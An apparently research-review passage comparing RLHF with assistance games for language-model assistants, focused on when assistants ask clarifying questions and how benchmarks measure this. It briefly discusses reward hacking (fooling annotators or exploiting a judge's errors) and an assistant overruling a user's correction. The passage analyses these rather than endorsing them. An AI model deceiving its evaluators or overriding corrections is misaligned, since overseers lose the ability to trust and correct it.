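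Pranav M R and colleagues describe their work as a value-of-information problem. They don't call it an assistance game, but it has most of the ingredients of one, including a user who knows something the assistant doesn't and a reward that depends on it. The reward doesn't account for the user's time. Each training conversation had a set number of questions, so the model never learned when to stop asking. When it could decide in simulation, it stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) instead uses coefficients in the prompt to steer when a single model asks.

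### Where RLHF differs

Developers usually train language-model assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or a variant of it. A model first learns to predict text and then to imitate good responses. Human annotators compare pairs of responses, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. It is usually trained using the noisily rational formula with two options. Finally, developers train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

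| | RLHF | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| Where human data enter | annotators' comparisons, before release | a model of the user in training, then the user's own actions |
| What training maximises | the predicted rating of a response | what the user wants from the whole interaction |
| What happens to doubt about θ | one estimate replaces it | the machine keeps a belief and updates it |
| When the machine asks | when annotators would have rated a question highly | when the answer is worth more than the trouble |

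The last row matters most for requests with two readings. Suppose 60% of people mean the first reading and 40% the second, and annotators prefer a correct answer to a clarifying question, and a question to a wrong answer. When they compare a direct answer to the first reading with a clarifying question, 60% choose the answer. The reward model scores the answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, and the assistant learns to give it. If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer 0, and asking first reduces the total by 0.1, users get 0.6 on average from the direct answer and would get 0.9 if the assistant asked first. The comparisons record how many annotators preferred each response, but not how much worse the other response was for them.

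In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw and colleagues similarly argue that training for highly rated single responses discourages questions. Lazarski and Fisac add that approval of individual outputs tends not to reflect their later effects. Both criticisms concern what annotators see. If annotators compared whole conversations, the conversation with the question would win 40% of the comparisons outright and lose the rest by only a small margin. It would still lose if preferences were counted, but it would win if annotators gave scores.

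One can therefore regard RLHF as a degenerate case of assistance. Shah and colleagues proved that assistance and reward learning are equivalent when all communication happens before any action, and RLHF collects its comparisons first. RLHF also replaces the belief about what people want with a single estimate, which their result does not require. By the averaging theorem, this loses nothing if the estimate is the mean of the belief and no more evidence will arrive. But each reply from a user provides more evidence. The user is also a different person from the annotators, so even a perfect estimate of their preferences leaves doubt about the user's.

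The two approaches are more alike in use than this view suggests, though it does explain what RLHF leaves out. AssistanceZero worked just as well without its search, when the trained network alone turned past events into actions. A language model trained by RLHF similarly turns a conversation into a response, and it too can respond to an objection if annotators rated such responses highly. The two differ in what training rewarded. One user's objection would not change what either network learned in training, so AssistanceZero would still act as if users generally wanted houses, and the language model would still produce what annotators liked.

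Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that assistance games remove an incentive to deceive. Annotators can be fooled, so RLHF may reward a response that only looks good, whereas in Minecraft a block either matches the blueprint or doesn't. For language models, they propose having one model play a user with a written task while another judges whether the conversation completed it. They expect less deception because the judge would know the task. This is plausible, but the judge would still be an imperfect estimate of what people want, and an assistant could learn to exploit its errors. They also suggest scoring code with tests that the user can't see, which would make the judge harder to fool, but only about what the tests cover.

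### Whether language models need the game

Large language models might acquire enough uncertainty and deference without anyone setting up an assistance game. REVOIR is partial evidence for this. All its guesses about what users mean come from an ordinary language model, which evidently has the knowledge an assistant needs in order to doubt its own interpretation.

It is less clear whether models act on their uncertainty. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) calls it an open question whether they respond to uncertainty by asking for clarification. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested three models on instructions to place a piece that could be confused with another. All three asked more often when their beliefs were more spread out, and their questions nearly always named the confusable piece. But their uncertainty did not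 predict well which placements would be wrong, so a rule that made a model hold back above some level of uncertainty would not have worked reliably.

More reasoning alone doesn't seem to help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to very high, and it asked very few questions at the top three. They suggest the model used the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to consider whether it needed more information. Their main tests used small or older models, so the strongest current models might do better.

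Benchmarks that test whether models ask clarifying questions can also mislead. One part of *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) gives models requests that lack crucial information and deducts points if their questions miss the most important gap. Every request in that part calls for a question, so a model that asks users too many questions could still score well.

These results suggest that models have usable uncertainty but need training or an explicit calculation to use it well. A formal game is one way to decide what to train or calculate. To test fairly whether it is the best way, researchers would need to train the same language model by RLHF and in an assistance game, with equal human data and computing power, and then give both versions to real users. None of these experiments does this. Laidlaw and colleagues left RLHF out of their Minecraft comparison because annotators would have struggled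 to judge single actions, such as a step to the left.

The experiments also measure how well assistants help users, not whether they defer to them. No user tried to switch an assistant off; the closest case was a player breaking a misplaced block. AssistanceZero responded well, but an assistant can easily accept a correction early in the game, when it still has much to learn. According to Milli and colleagues' results, a machine that has worked out what someone wants should sometimes overrule that person. A study could test whether assistants do this by asking players to break a correct block when the house is almost finished and recording whether the assistant puts it back.
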